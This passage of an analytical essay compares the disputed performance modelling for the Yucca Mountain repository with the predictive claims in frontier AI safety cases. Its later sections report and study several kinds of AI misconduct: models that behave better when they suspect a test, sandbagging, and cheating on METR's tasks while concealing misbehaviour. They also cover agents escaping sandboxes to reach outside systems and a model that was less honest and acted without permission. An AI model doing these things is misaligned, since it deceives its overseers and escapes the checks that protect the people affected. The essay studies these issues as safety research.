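The members then rated the work as a whole on a scale of "weak", "moderate" and "strong". They judged the technical basis for the department's performance estimates to be "weak to moderate", mainly because they had doubts about the basis for the models and the amount of data. They described each part's strengths and weaknesses but gave no formula for combining them, so the verdict is a collective expert judgment. It deserves some of the caution that Shrader-Frechette urged toward the department's experts, although the Board published its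 questions and reasons.

In its detailed findings, the Board said the department understood earthquakes and the average properties of the rock layers well, but understood poorly how water moves through faults. The largest gap concerned corrosion of the packages. The department's research had shown that salts could keep water liquid on the packages' surfaces at up to 165°C, the highest temperature expected there, but it had very few relevant corrosion data between 90°C and 120°C and essentially none above that.

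The Board wrote that there was "no fully satisfactory way of validating the results", given how long the waste must stay isolated. The assessment linked its 50 or so models and submodels and its 1,000 parameters in such complex ways that analysts often had to rerun the calculation to find out what a change would do. The Board said that producing performance estimates was no problem, but developing confidence in them would take significant effort. It advised the department to treat understanding the repository as comparable in importance to showing numerical compliance, and it doubted that the assessment alone could ever demonstrate safety with confidence.

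Despite its criticisms, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board did not reject the project. It thought the department's 2001 analyses were considerably better than those of 2000. It also considered package lifetimes of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of years "not out of the question" under milder conditions, provided that research continued and turned up no major surprises. Later that year, the Board's chairman told the Senate that the Board's view would probably improve if the department carried out all the Board's recommendations and found no surprises.

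The Board separated confidence in the model from confidence in the site. It had "limited confidence" in the performance estimates but said that this was not an assessment of Yucca Mountain, and it had found no single factor that would automatically rule the site out. The distinction is sound, because doubting the model does not show whether the site is good or bad. If a model gives a dose of 0.02 mSv a year but could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true dose could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 2 mSv a year.

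If the model is a decision-maker's main reason for thinking that the site is safe, however, doubts about the model weaken that reason without providing evidence of danger. The 1992 evaluation counted the lack of a disqualifying factor in the site's favor, but the Board did not. It took no position on whether the government should go ahead, and left policy-makers to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable.

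### The corrosion dispute

The gap in the high-temperature data led to an open dispute in 2003 over crevice corrosion, which attacks metal inside narrow spaces. According to the attachment to a letter by the Board's chairman, Garrick (2007), the metal's protective film needs an oxidizer, such as dissolved oxygen, which soon runs short in the crevice. The small area of metal inside then corrodes quickly because it is electrically connected to the much larger protected surface outside. The dissolving metal makes the water in the crevice acidic, and chloride moves in to balance the charge. This produces hydrochloric acid, which dissolves the film, so the process can sustain itself.

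In October 2003 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board wrote to Margaret Chu, who directed the Department of Energy's waste program. The letter, reprinted in the *NWTRB 2003 Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy*, drew on laboratory tests of Alloy 22 in concentrated calcium chloride. Crevice corrosion was almost certain to start at about 140°C, or at about 150°C with nitrate added to slow it, and the waste packages would reach about 180°C. The Board concluded that the design's high temperatures "will result in perforation of the waste packages", but that perforation was unlikely below 95°C. It added that the department should not use the total system performance assessment to dismiss the problem.

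Chu replied within a week. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca project director Chu disputes corrosion*, she said the data did not support "such definitive conclusions" because the results depended on "extreme and unlikely environmental conditions". She promised not to use the assessment to dismiss the Board's concerns. She noted that the concerns were about the repository's operating temperature, not about whether Yucca Mountain could hold waste safely.

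The Board reported that November that limited data suggested dust in the tunnels contained enough calcium and magnesium chloride to form the harmful brines (Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, 2003). The department had pointed to experiments in which corrosive conditions lasted only briefly. The Board answered that those experiments used metal samples without crevices and covered only narrow ranges of temperature and humidity.

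Eight months later, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board changed its mind after new information persuaded it that the dust was unlikely to contain significant amounts of calcium chloride. The tests therefore did not represent the conditions expected on the packages, and Chu had been right that the conclusion was too definite. The Board had relied on a weak assumption about dust to get from a good laboratory result to a prediction about the mountain, and critics of repository models accuse modelers of relying on weak assumptions in the same way.

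The dispute continued because the department then found that mixtures of sodium and potassium salts could form brines even at 200°C. Unlike calcium chloride, these salts were likely to be in the dust. The department reduced the problem to five questions: can brines form at high temperature, will they persist, will they be corrosive, will they start localized corrosion, and will that corrosion get through the wall? A single "no" would justify leaving the process out of the assessment, and the department's contractor, Bechtel SAIC Company, recommended doing so.

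The Board agreed that the method was reasonable, but the answers were in doubt. At a workshop in September 2006, specialists seemed to agree only that brines could form. If each of the other four steps had an even chance of occurring, given the ones before it, the chance of penetration would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That is far above the rules' cut-off for ignoring unlikely events, which works out at 0.01% over 10,000 years. The department could also leave out a process that would not significantly change the dose, but to show this it would need to know how many packages the corrosion would penetrate and when.

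Some experiments seemed to conflict. One group saw localized corrosion at 160°C and 220°C, even in brine with 7.4 times as much nitrate as chloride. Another saw none at 150–180°C, but measured uniform corrosion of 1 to 10 micrometres a year. The first group used closed vessels that kept acid gases in, while the second let the gases escape. Corrosion at 10 micrometres a year would take 2,000 years to penetrate the shell. The packages would not stay that hot for so long, but a few centuries at that rate would still remove several millimetres.

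The last of the five questions, whether corrosion would get through the wall, depended on how quickly it slows down. An analysis for the Electric Power Research Institute assumed that depth grows as a power of time:

d(t) = d₁ × (t/t₁)ⁿ

With n = 0.5, it put the deepest attack at about 5 mm after 200 years. If the corrosion continued, it would go through the 20 mm wall after 3,200 years. With no slowing (n = 1), corrosion that reached 5 mm in 200 years would go through the wall after 800 years. The institute's analysts thought that experiments supported an n of about 0.1, which would keep the attack under 1 mm for 2,000 years.

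The Board's two corrosion specialists doubted that laboratory tests could settle the value. Changing the material pressed against the metal from a ceramic to a plastic had greatly changed how the metal corroded, and crevice corrosion seldom stops by itself in industrial use. The specialists suggested that the department instead analyze the liquid inside a crevice to see whether nitrate moves in more readily than chloride. If it does, it should protect the metal there.

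Garrick also found it puzzling that the department's assessment included localized corrosion caused by seeping water but excluded localized corrosion caused by damp dust. He wrote that including corrosion from dust would make the assessment more credible, even if it made no difference to the dose. In its reply that November, the Department of Energy (2007) called the range of opinions and data from the workshop instrumental to a thorough assessment, but it still left corrosion from dust out of the license application.

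### The license application and the staff's evaluation

By then the Board also objected that the assessment did not describe what the department's scientists expected to happen. To represent very rare earthquake shaking, for example, analysts had scaled up some real recordings more than a hundredfold, producing peak accelerations of up to 20 times gravity. The Board considered such motions physically unrealistic, and rocks still balanced precariously at the site suggested that the ground had never shaken nearly so hard. The department answered that exaggerating the shaking did no harm because the repository still met the limit.

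That answer is fair about compliance, but it did not help anyone who wanted to know how the repository would behave. In a December 2005 letter, the Board called the assessment "in general, unrealistic" (Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, 2006). It asked the department to prepare a realistic analysis alongside the compliance case.

In its 2008 letter on the license application, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board was more favorable but still had reservations. It suggested that the assessment might be the most complex and ambitious of its kind ever undertaken, and said that years of work had significantly advanced understanding of the site. But it found some parts of the modeling better supported than others. The estimates of water flow through the mountain as a whole agreed with scientific understanding, but the modelers had statistically adjusted their infiltration results, without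 a strong technical basis, to bring them closer to field measurements. The assessment also combined cautious assumptions with optimistic ones.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff completed its safety evaluation in 2014 and 2015, after a federal court ordered the agency to resume its review. The staff found the Department of Energy's models acceptable under Part 63, the rule for Yucca Mountain, but did not recommend authorizing construction, because the department had not obtained the necessary land and water rights.

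The two bodies could both be right because they answered different questions. The staff had to decide whether there was a reasonable expectation that the dose would stay below a limit. The Board asked how well the department understood the repository and how well supported its estimates were. In the application, the highest mean dose within 10,000 years was about one-sixtieth of the limit. If that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the department's understanding would be limited, but every dose in the range would comply. The exaggerated earthquakes would likewise make the assessment a less accurate description of the repository without weakening it as a test of compliance.

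The bodies were also judging different documents. "Weak to moderate" described the work available in late 2001, and the department did several more years of research before it applied for a license.

This explanation does not fully cover the corrosion caused by dust. Part 63 requires a technical basis for leaving a process out, so the staff's finding implies that the department had an adequate one. The Board had considered the same exclusion in 2008 and wanted stronger support for it. The two bodies were answering nearly the same question but disagreed about how much evidence was enough. Early failure of many packages could raise the dose by far more than a factor of ten, so the disagreement could matter even with the large margin below the limit.

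In 2003, Nevada's lawyer said the state's own studies predicted corrosion in a cool repository as well as a hot one. A licensing hearing would have been the place to examine this prediction, but the hearing never resumed after its suspension in 2011. Nevada has therefore not had the chance to argue the point before the licensing board or to question the Department of Energy's witnesses about it.

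## Which objections reach the predictive claims in AI safety cases

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have also begun to write safety cases. Like a repository applicant, they have to argue before a system goes into use that it will not do serious harm. Most of their evidence comes from tests of the model's behavior.

### What an AI safety case predicts

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. It defines a safety case as a developer's argument that a group of AI systems, used in a specific setting, has an acceptably low probability of causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. It gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability. The argument covers a fixed period, called the "deployment window", and extending that period requires a reassessment.

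Two of their four kinds of argument depend most directly on predicting the model's behavior. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team, acting as an attacker, lists ways a user or the model itself might cause one. It then designs "proxy tasks" that any model able to carry out the real plan could also do. The developer trains the model on these tasks and, if the model still fails, concludes that it lacks the ability. The model must also stay incapable throughout the window, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.

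In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that it won't, because it has behaved well in many kinds of reliable tests and will keep doing so. The other two kinds are control arguments, which rely on safeguards around the model, and deference arguments, which rely on the advice of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, added that such a case will often have to cover widespread deployment, in which many people use a model in open-ended ways. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the International AI Safety Report takes its definition of a safety case from these two proposals, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the same work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured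 safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

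In 2025, Google DeepMind published a worked example of a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case addresses "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the best humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument from outside the company, which took about four person-months.

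Writers on AI safety cases cite nuclear power and aviation as precedents, but they do not appear to draw on the dispute over repository models. Some work on machine learning, such as *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), does cite Oreskes and colleagues, but it deals with models used in scientific computing. Applying the repository objections to AI safety cases is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, and writers on AI safety cases might not accept all of it.

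### A safe model and one that recognizes tests

Nonuniqueness is probably the most serious objection for AI. A safe model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can produce the same test results, much as aquifers A and B produced the same water levels.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to calculate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that an unsafe model does something harmful in a share pᵤ of cases and a safer model in a share pₛ. After n independent tests with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

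P(clean | unsafe) / P(clean | safer) = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

With pᵤ at 1% and pₛ at 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely as the less safe one to pass 520 tests without a failure. A well-known public set of harmful prompts is that size. Such a result is good evidence, and Kaur argues that critics who dismiss these tests altogether are wrong.

The calculation assumes that the model treats a test like any other request. Suppose, for illustration, that the unsafe model recognizes half of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Its rate of harm during testing falls to 0.5%, the same as the safer model's, and the ratio is exactly 1 however many tests are run. If the unsafe model recognizes more than half, a clean result is slight evidence that the model is the unsafe one. Kaur adds that when a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, evidence from different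 tests does not accumulate as it would from independent tests.

Recent experiments show that models sometimes recognize tests. *SayDo* (2026) covers hazardous tasks given either as single requests or as "closed-loop" episodes, in which a model controls a simulated robot. In the cases where researchers could see the model's reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of single requests and 6% of closed-loop episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

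For common kinds of misbehavior, an effect of this size would not matter much. If a model suspected a test in 19% of episodes and had those two rates, its overall measured rate would be about 36% instead of 39%. Suspicion may not cause the difference, because some tasks may look both more like tests and more obviously dangerous. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, an operator explicitly told a model to pour something. The model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but it poured anyway.

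The measured rates could be too low, though, because they count only suspicion that appears in a model's visible reasoning. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six other ways of measuring this ability on open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that seldom mentions being tested may therefore still respond differently to requests that look like tests.

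A second objection to inability claims is that a model can deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues found no proof in DeepMind's safety case that Gemini had not sandbagged. They judged that the stealth tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the ability in real use. As with the water levels, the tests are much stronger evidence about what they measure than about what safety depends on.

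Control arguments are less exposed because the developer assumes from the start that the model may try its best to do harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case in which the possibility that a model recognizes tests remains an open doubt, and rates that doubt "high" for the inability branch and "inapplicable" to the control branches. "Inapplicable" may be too strong, because OpenAI now checks its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those models held back, the containment would look stronger than it is.

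### Retraining after a failed test

When a groundwater model fails a test, modelers can readjust it until it fits the data, which produces "forced empirical adequacy". AI developers can do something similar by training a model that misbehaves in a test until it passes. They then can't easily tell whether the training removed the tendency to misbehave or only taught the model not to show it in that kind of test. Kaur makes a related distinction between having a safety property and "having learned to pass".

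METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised the problem after examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehavior. METR was reassured that this behavior was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if later models looked much better behaved, which developers would normally present as progress, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

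Training can cause this problem even when developers follow good advice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training environments. Graders can penalize only the exploits they notice, so the penalty discourages getting caught as well as exploiting flaws. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The reasoning is then somewhat like the water levels that the Yucca Mountain modelers held back from calibration, because nobody has directly trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

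Retraining an AI model changes the system that people will use and may make it safer, whereas adjusting a groundwater model leaves the aquifer unchanged. The objection therefore applies to the evidence and not necessarily to the AI model itself. If a model fails 50 tests, is trained on them and then passes all 50, its second score is weak evidence of how it would do on others. New tests could show whether the improvement carries over, but only if the model doesn't also recognize those as tests.

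### Test environments that were not sealed

Oreskes and colleagues argued that a prediction about an open system depends on conditions that nobody has listed or checked. In AI testing, one such condition is that the test environment is isolated. Companies have studied dangerous skills such as hacking inside sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no route to outside systems.

This assumption failed more than once in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into the real systems of outside organizations. In September, an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

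A leak of this kind undermines the claim that testing or training the model is safe. Under OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training, the developer has to establish containment as part of the case, and the July incident was direct evidence against it. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and now recommends training frontier models with no live internet access. A leak also undermines claims based on the test score, because an agent that can obtain information from outside may succeed by finding the answers rather than by using the skill the test was designed to measure.

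Sealing a test environment may still be possible despite these incidents, because engineers design the sandbox and can attack it repeatedly to look for gaps, whereas geologists cannot inspect every fracture in a mountain. Openness is harder to deal with once the public starts using a model. Clymer and colleagues call a difference between the conditions of testing and use a "distribution shift". For example, the public may put far more collective effort than the evaluators did into finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Users can also connect the model to software that the red team never tried. In a paper published in November and covered in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A user can, for instance, change the context gradually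 over a long conversation.

Wide use also exposes rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically in one of every 100,000 uses, 520 tests have about a 0.5% chance of catching it, but ten million uses would produce about a hundred cases. Kaur calculates that if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than half of p. Shrader-Frechette made a similar complaint about describing a mountain from a few dozen boreholes. Developers can run far more tests than geologists can drill holes, but they also have to rule out much rarer events.

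### Uncertainty about what the tests measure

METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that the choice of concept can matter more than the stated statistical uncertainty. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's cheating made the horizon difficult to estimate. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

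| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | more than 270 | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the interval around the lowest spans only a factor of eight. Someone who saw only the first row would think 40 hours was near the upper limit. The percolation estimates at Yucca Mountain misled people similarly, because their narrow range held only under one concept of how water moved. Testing Sol on more tasks might narrow the interval in the first row, but it would not show which row to use.

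The interval in the second row is enormous for a more ordinary reason. Once METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Both a shortage of data and uncertainty about the concept contributed to the problem, and tasks better guarded against cheating would reduce both.

The appropriate row depends on the claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the model cannot complete a month of research within the rules, counting cheating as failure makes sense. If the claim is that the model cannot get around its safeguards, cheating is evidence of that skill, and counting it as failure would hide the evidence. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in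 AI capabilities. That may well be right, but the prediction then rests mainly on the trend continuing.

A safety case can also go wrong earlier, in its account of how harm would happen, which plays much the same role as a repository's conceptual model. In DeepMind's account, severe harm required stealth at the level of the best humans. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents that required no stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more.

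The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A scheming model with the same access could presumably cause the same damage on purpose, so the example still applies even if DeepMind replies that its case was about deliberate scheming, not accidents. If a model could do that, a low score on stealth tests would not rule out severe harm, just as accurate measurements of the rock's pores could not rule out fast flow through its fractures.

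According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on a full list of hazards before operation begins, but this is infeasible for AI because some capabilities and risks become apparent only in tests that resemble real use. Repository analysts also had to decide what to include, but they could draw on what geologists already knew about rock and water.

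### Where the comparison with repositories fails

Unlike repository modelers, AI developers can soon check many of their predictions. NEA's *Post-Closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) covers safety arguments that typically extend to hundreds of thousands of years. AI models are deployed for far less time, and developers can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions. AI evaluators can therefore correct their methods when predictions fail, as weather forecasters do.

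METR has already done something like a post-audit of an AI safety prediction. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, it predicted that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain serious risks. A few months later, it examined a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which it found to be in line with the trend.

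However, this check supports the forecast of ability more than the claim of safety. Catastrophes should be rare even if a safety case is badly wrong, so their absence is weak evidence. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe during the window at 0.1%, but it is really 5%. The likelihood ratio of the 5% estimate to the 0.1% estimate after a window without a catastrophe is 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, which barely changes the odds. After ten such windows, the ratio is still about 0.6. Incidents and near misses are more frequent and therefore more informative, if somebody notices and reports them.

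When a groundwater prediction fails, hydrologists can usually trust Darcy's law and look for the error elsewhere. AI developers have no comparable law connecting a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in new situations. When a model fails a test, its developer may not know whether the fault lies in one part of the training or in the whole explanation of why the model behaves well. The growth of time horizons is somewhat regular, but it describes what models can do rather than what they will do, and no theory predicts when it should stop. Clymer and colleagues thought that justifying a claim that a powerful model is not faking good behavior would probably require fundamental research advances.

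Finally, the system itself keeps changing. The Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer model was worse. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI canceled the newer model's release. The tests did detect the regression, but good results for the older model had not predicted how the newer one would behave.

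Some safety arguments nevertheless apply one model's results to later models. DeepMind defines critical levels of dangerous capabilities and sets an "alert threshold" for each. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of testing will not reach the critical level. The reviewers object that developers are actively trying to build some of these abilities, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. The flow of water through Yucca Mountain may also change slowly with the climate, but no one is deliberately trying to increase it. The reviewers want a safety case to specify what observed behavior would make it invalid.

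## Whether the repository answers would work for AI safety cases

Repository applicants had several ways to argue for safety without an accurate forecast. They could put an upper limit on the harm, gather the most evidence for the models that mattered most, accept assumptions set by regulation, and keep checking until the repository was sealed. AI developers already use a version of each method, though some work less well for a product that changes every few months.

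### Bounding what a model could do

A developer that claims its model cannot help anyone cause serious harm can make the model as dangerous as possible and test the result, without having to predict how people will use it. The developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated the worst-case risks of OpenAI's model gpt-oss before the company published its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and retrain it. The researchers first trained the model until it almost never refused harmful requests, much as repository analysts remove a barrier and recalculate the dose. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology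 and hacking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on all but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

An analyst who bounds a quantity has to know which direction is worse. For an ability this is usually clear, since a model that can do more can also give an attacker more help. The harder part is finding the worst case. In the repository formula D(x) ≤ D(x_max), the analyst knows x_max. A developer knows only the strongest version that its own staff managed to produce. If x* is that version, then

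D(x*) ≤ D(x_max)

so the test gives a lower limit on the worst case, when a safety case needs an upper one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short. Their training data were limited, they gave the model only basic tools, and someone might gain more by retraining it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, none of the additional methods they tried in hacking improved the score by more than four percentage points. That suggests they were near the ceiling for the methods they knew, but it says little about methods that people have yet to invent.

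For claims about behavior, a developer can't assume that either the more capable or the less capable version of a model is the worst case. A more capable model may follow instructions better, but OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### A trial with 153 novices

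Tests of what people can do with a model avoid some of these problems, but their results go out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

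Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

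A developer would care most about the upper end of that interval, because it supports a claim that the models multiplied novices' chances by no more than about 2.6. That claim is reasonable for typical novices using mid-2025 models. But OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model during the trial, and by late September 2026 they had reached GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the tools and people's skill in using them will improve.

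The interval describes uncertainty about the models in the trial, and a larger trial would only have measured those models more precisely. To apply the result to a later model, a developer has to assume how fast the effect grows. If the true figure were 1.42 and each new generation multiplied it by 1.5, an invented rate, the figure after two generations would be 3.2, outside the interval.

Repeating the trial for every model is hardly practical. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, whereas OpenAI was testing GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A slow trial can still help developers interpret faster tests. Models had done very well on written biology tests, and the specialists and forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 27% of participants with access to models to complete the core tasks. About a fifth of that share did. Written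 tests therefore probably overstated how much the models of 2025 could help beginners, which made them a cautious measure of the risk from beginners. They may be less cautious for experts, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Separate evidence for the most important claims

In their white paper on repositories, the regulators asked for the most evidence where the decision depended most on a model. OpenAI now describes a similar principle for AI. During training, when the company is less certain how an AI model will behave, it relies more on containment and monitoring. As the AI model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behavior and on controls built into the system, so the evidence about behavior has to be strongest before a public release.

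The evidence should also come from different sources, so that one mistake does not undermine all of it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reported results from four biology tests of its own and four from SecureBio, a nonprofit, but all eight depended on the same retraining. If the retraining failed to bring out some ability, all eight scores would be too low. One of SecureBio's tests was also an updated version of a test that OpenAI normally uses. The safety case for Yucca Mountain had a similar weakness, because four of its six "pillars" relied on the same performance assessment. A laboratory trial would have been more independent, because it measures what people achieve rather than how well the model answers questions.

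OpenAI has since arranged for more varied evidence. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

- training has not given models an incentive to work against their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behavior;
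- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Another assessor, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings. Evidence from training records, everyday use and a model's internals could reveal a problem that behavioral tests miss because the model detects that it is being tested.

The assessors still depend on OpenAI for access. Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how this limits its conclusions. thezvi approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

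### How much confidence the argument deserves

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far doubts about each part of a safety case reduce confidence in the whole. It examines a small piece of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The piece has seven components that must all hold, and 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component.

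If confidence in each of the seven components is 99.3%, two methods put the confidence in all seven at about 95%. The first assumes the components are independent and multiplies the separate figures, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The second adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves about 95%. At 90% confidence in each component, the first method gives 48% and the second gives only 30%. The second method is useful when several components rest on the same evaluation, because it gives a minimum that holds even if the doubts are related.

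Barrett and colleagues thought such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future, and probably harder still for a full safety case. Several different arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments that each deserve 90% confidence would both fail only 1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats both, they will both fail at least 5% of the time.

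They also distinguish a probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A developer might claim that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and be 95% confident in the argument. If the chance is 10% when the argument is wrong (an invented figure), the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, six times the figure in the claim. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, as most of it came from the less likely model in the earlier repository example.

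Someone still has to supply the individual probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The paper tests a version that uses language models instead of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Car and aircraft makers have engineering standards that set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI developers have no such standard, so they must decide for themselves how much is enough.

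### Choosing the attacker in advance

At Yucca Mountain, regulators specified the farmer's habits and the single borehole so that nobody had to predict them. An AI developer can similarly specify an attacker and ask what that attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch.

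Without an assumption like this, the worst case has no limit, since a rich enough attacker could build its own model. Assuming the same attacker each time also makes it possible to compare models. But an attacker, unlike a future farmer, will look for whatever the scenario left out. The assumptions also become outdated. If the cost of a given amount of training halves every year, a $5 million budget will buy eight times as much training after three years. OpenAI also chose this attacker itself, whereas a regulator chose the farmer.

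OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download, and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. The comparison erred mostly on the side of caution, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models to make them more dangerous. But they warn that several releases that each add little risk could together add a lot. If each new model is 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, the tenth will be 55% better than the first.

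Developers could instead agree on thresholds that apply to every company. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross one. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A fixed measure would prevent some arguments, as the fixed volume of well water did. However, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous through better reasoning without getting closer to a threshold based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values.

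### Checking after release, and models that nobody can recall

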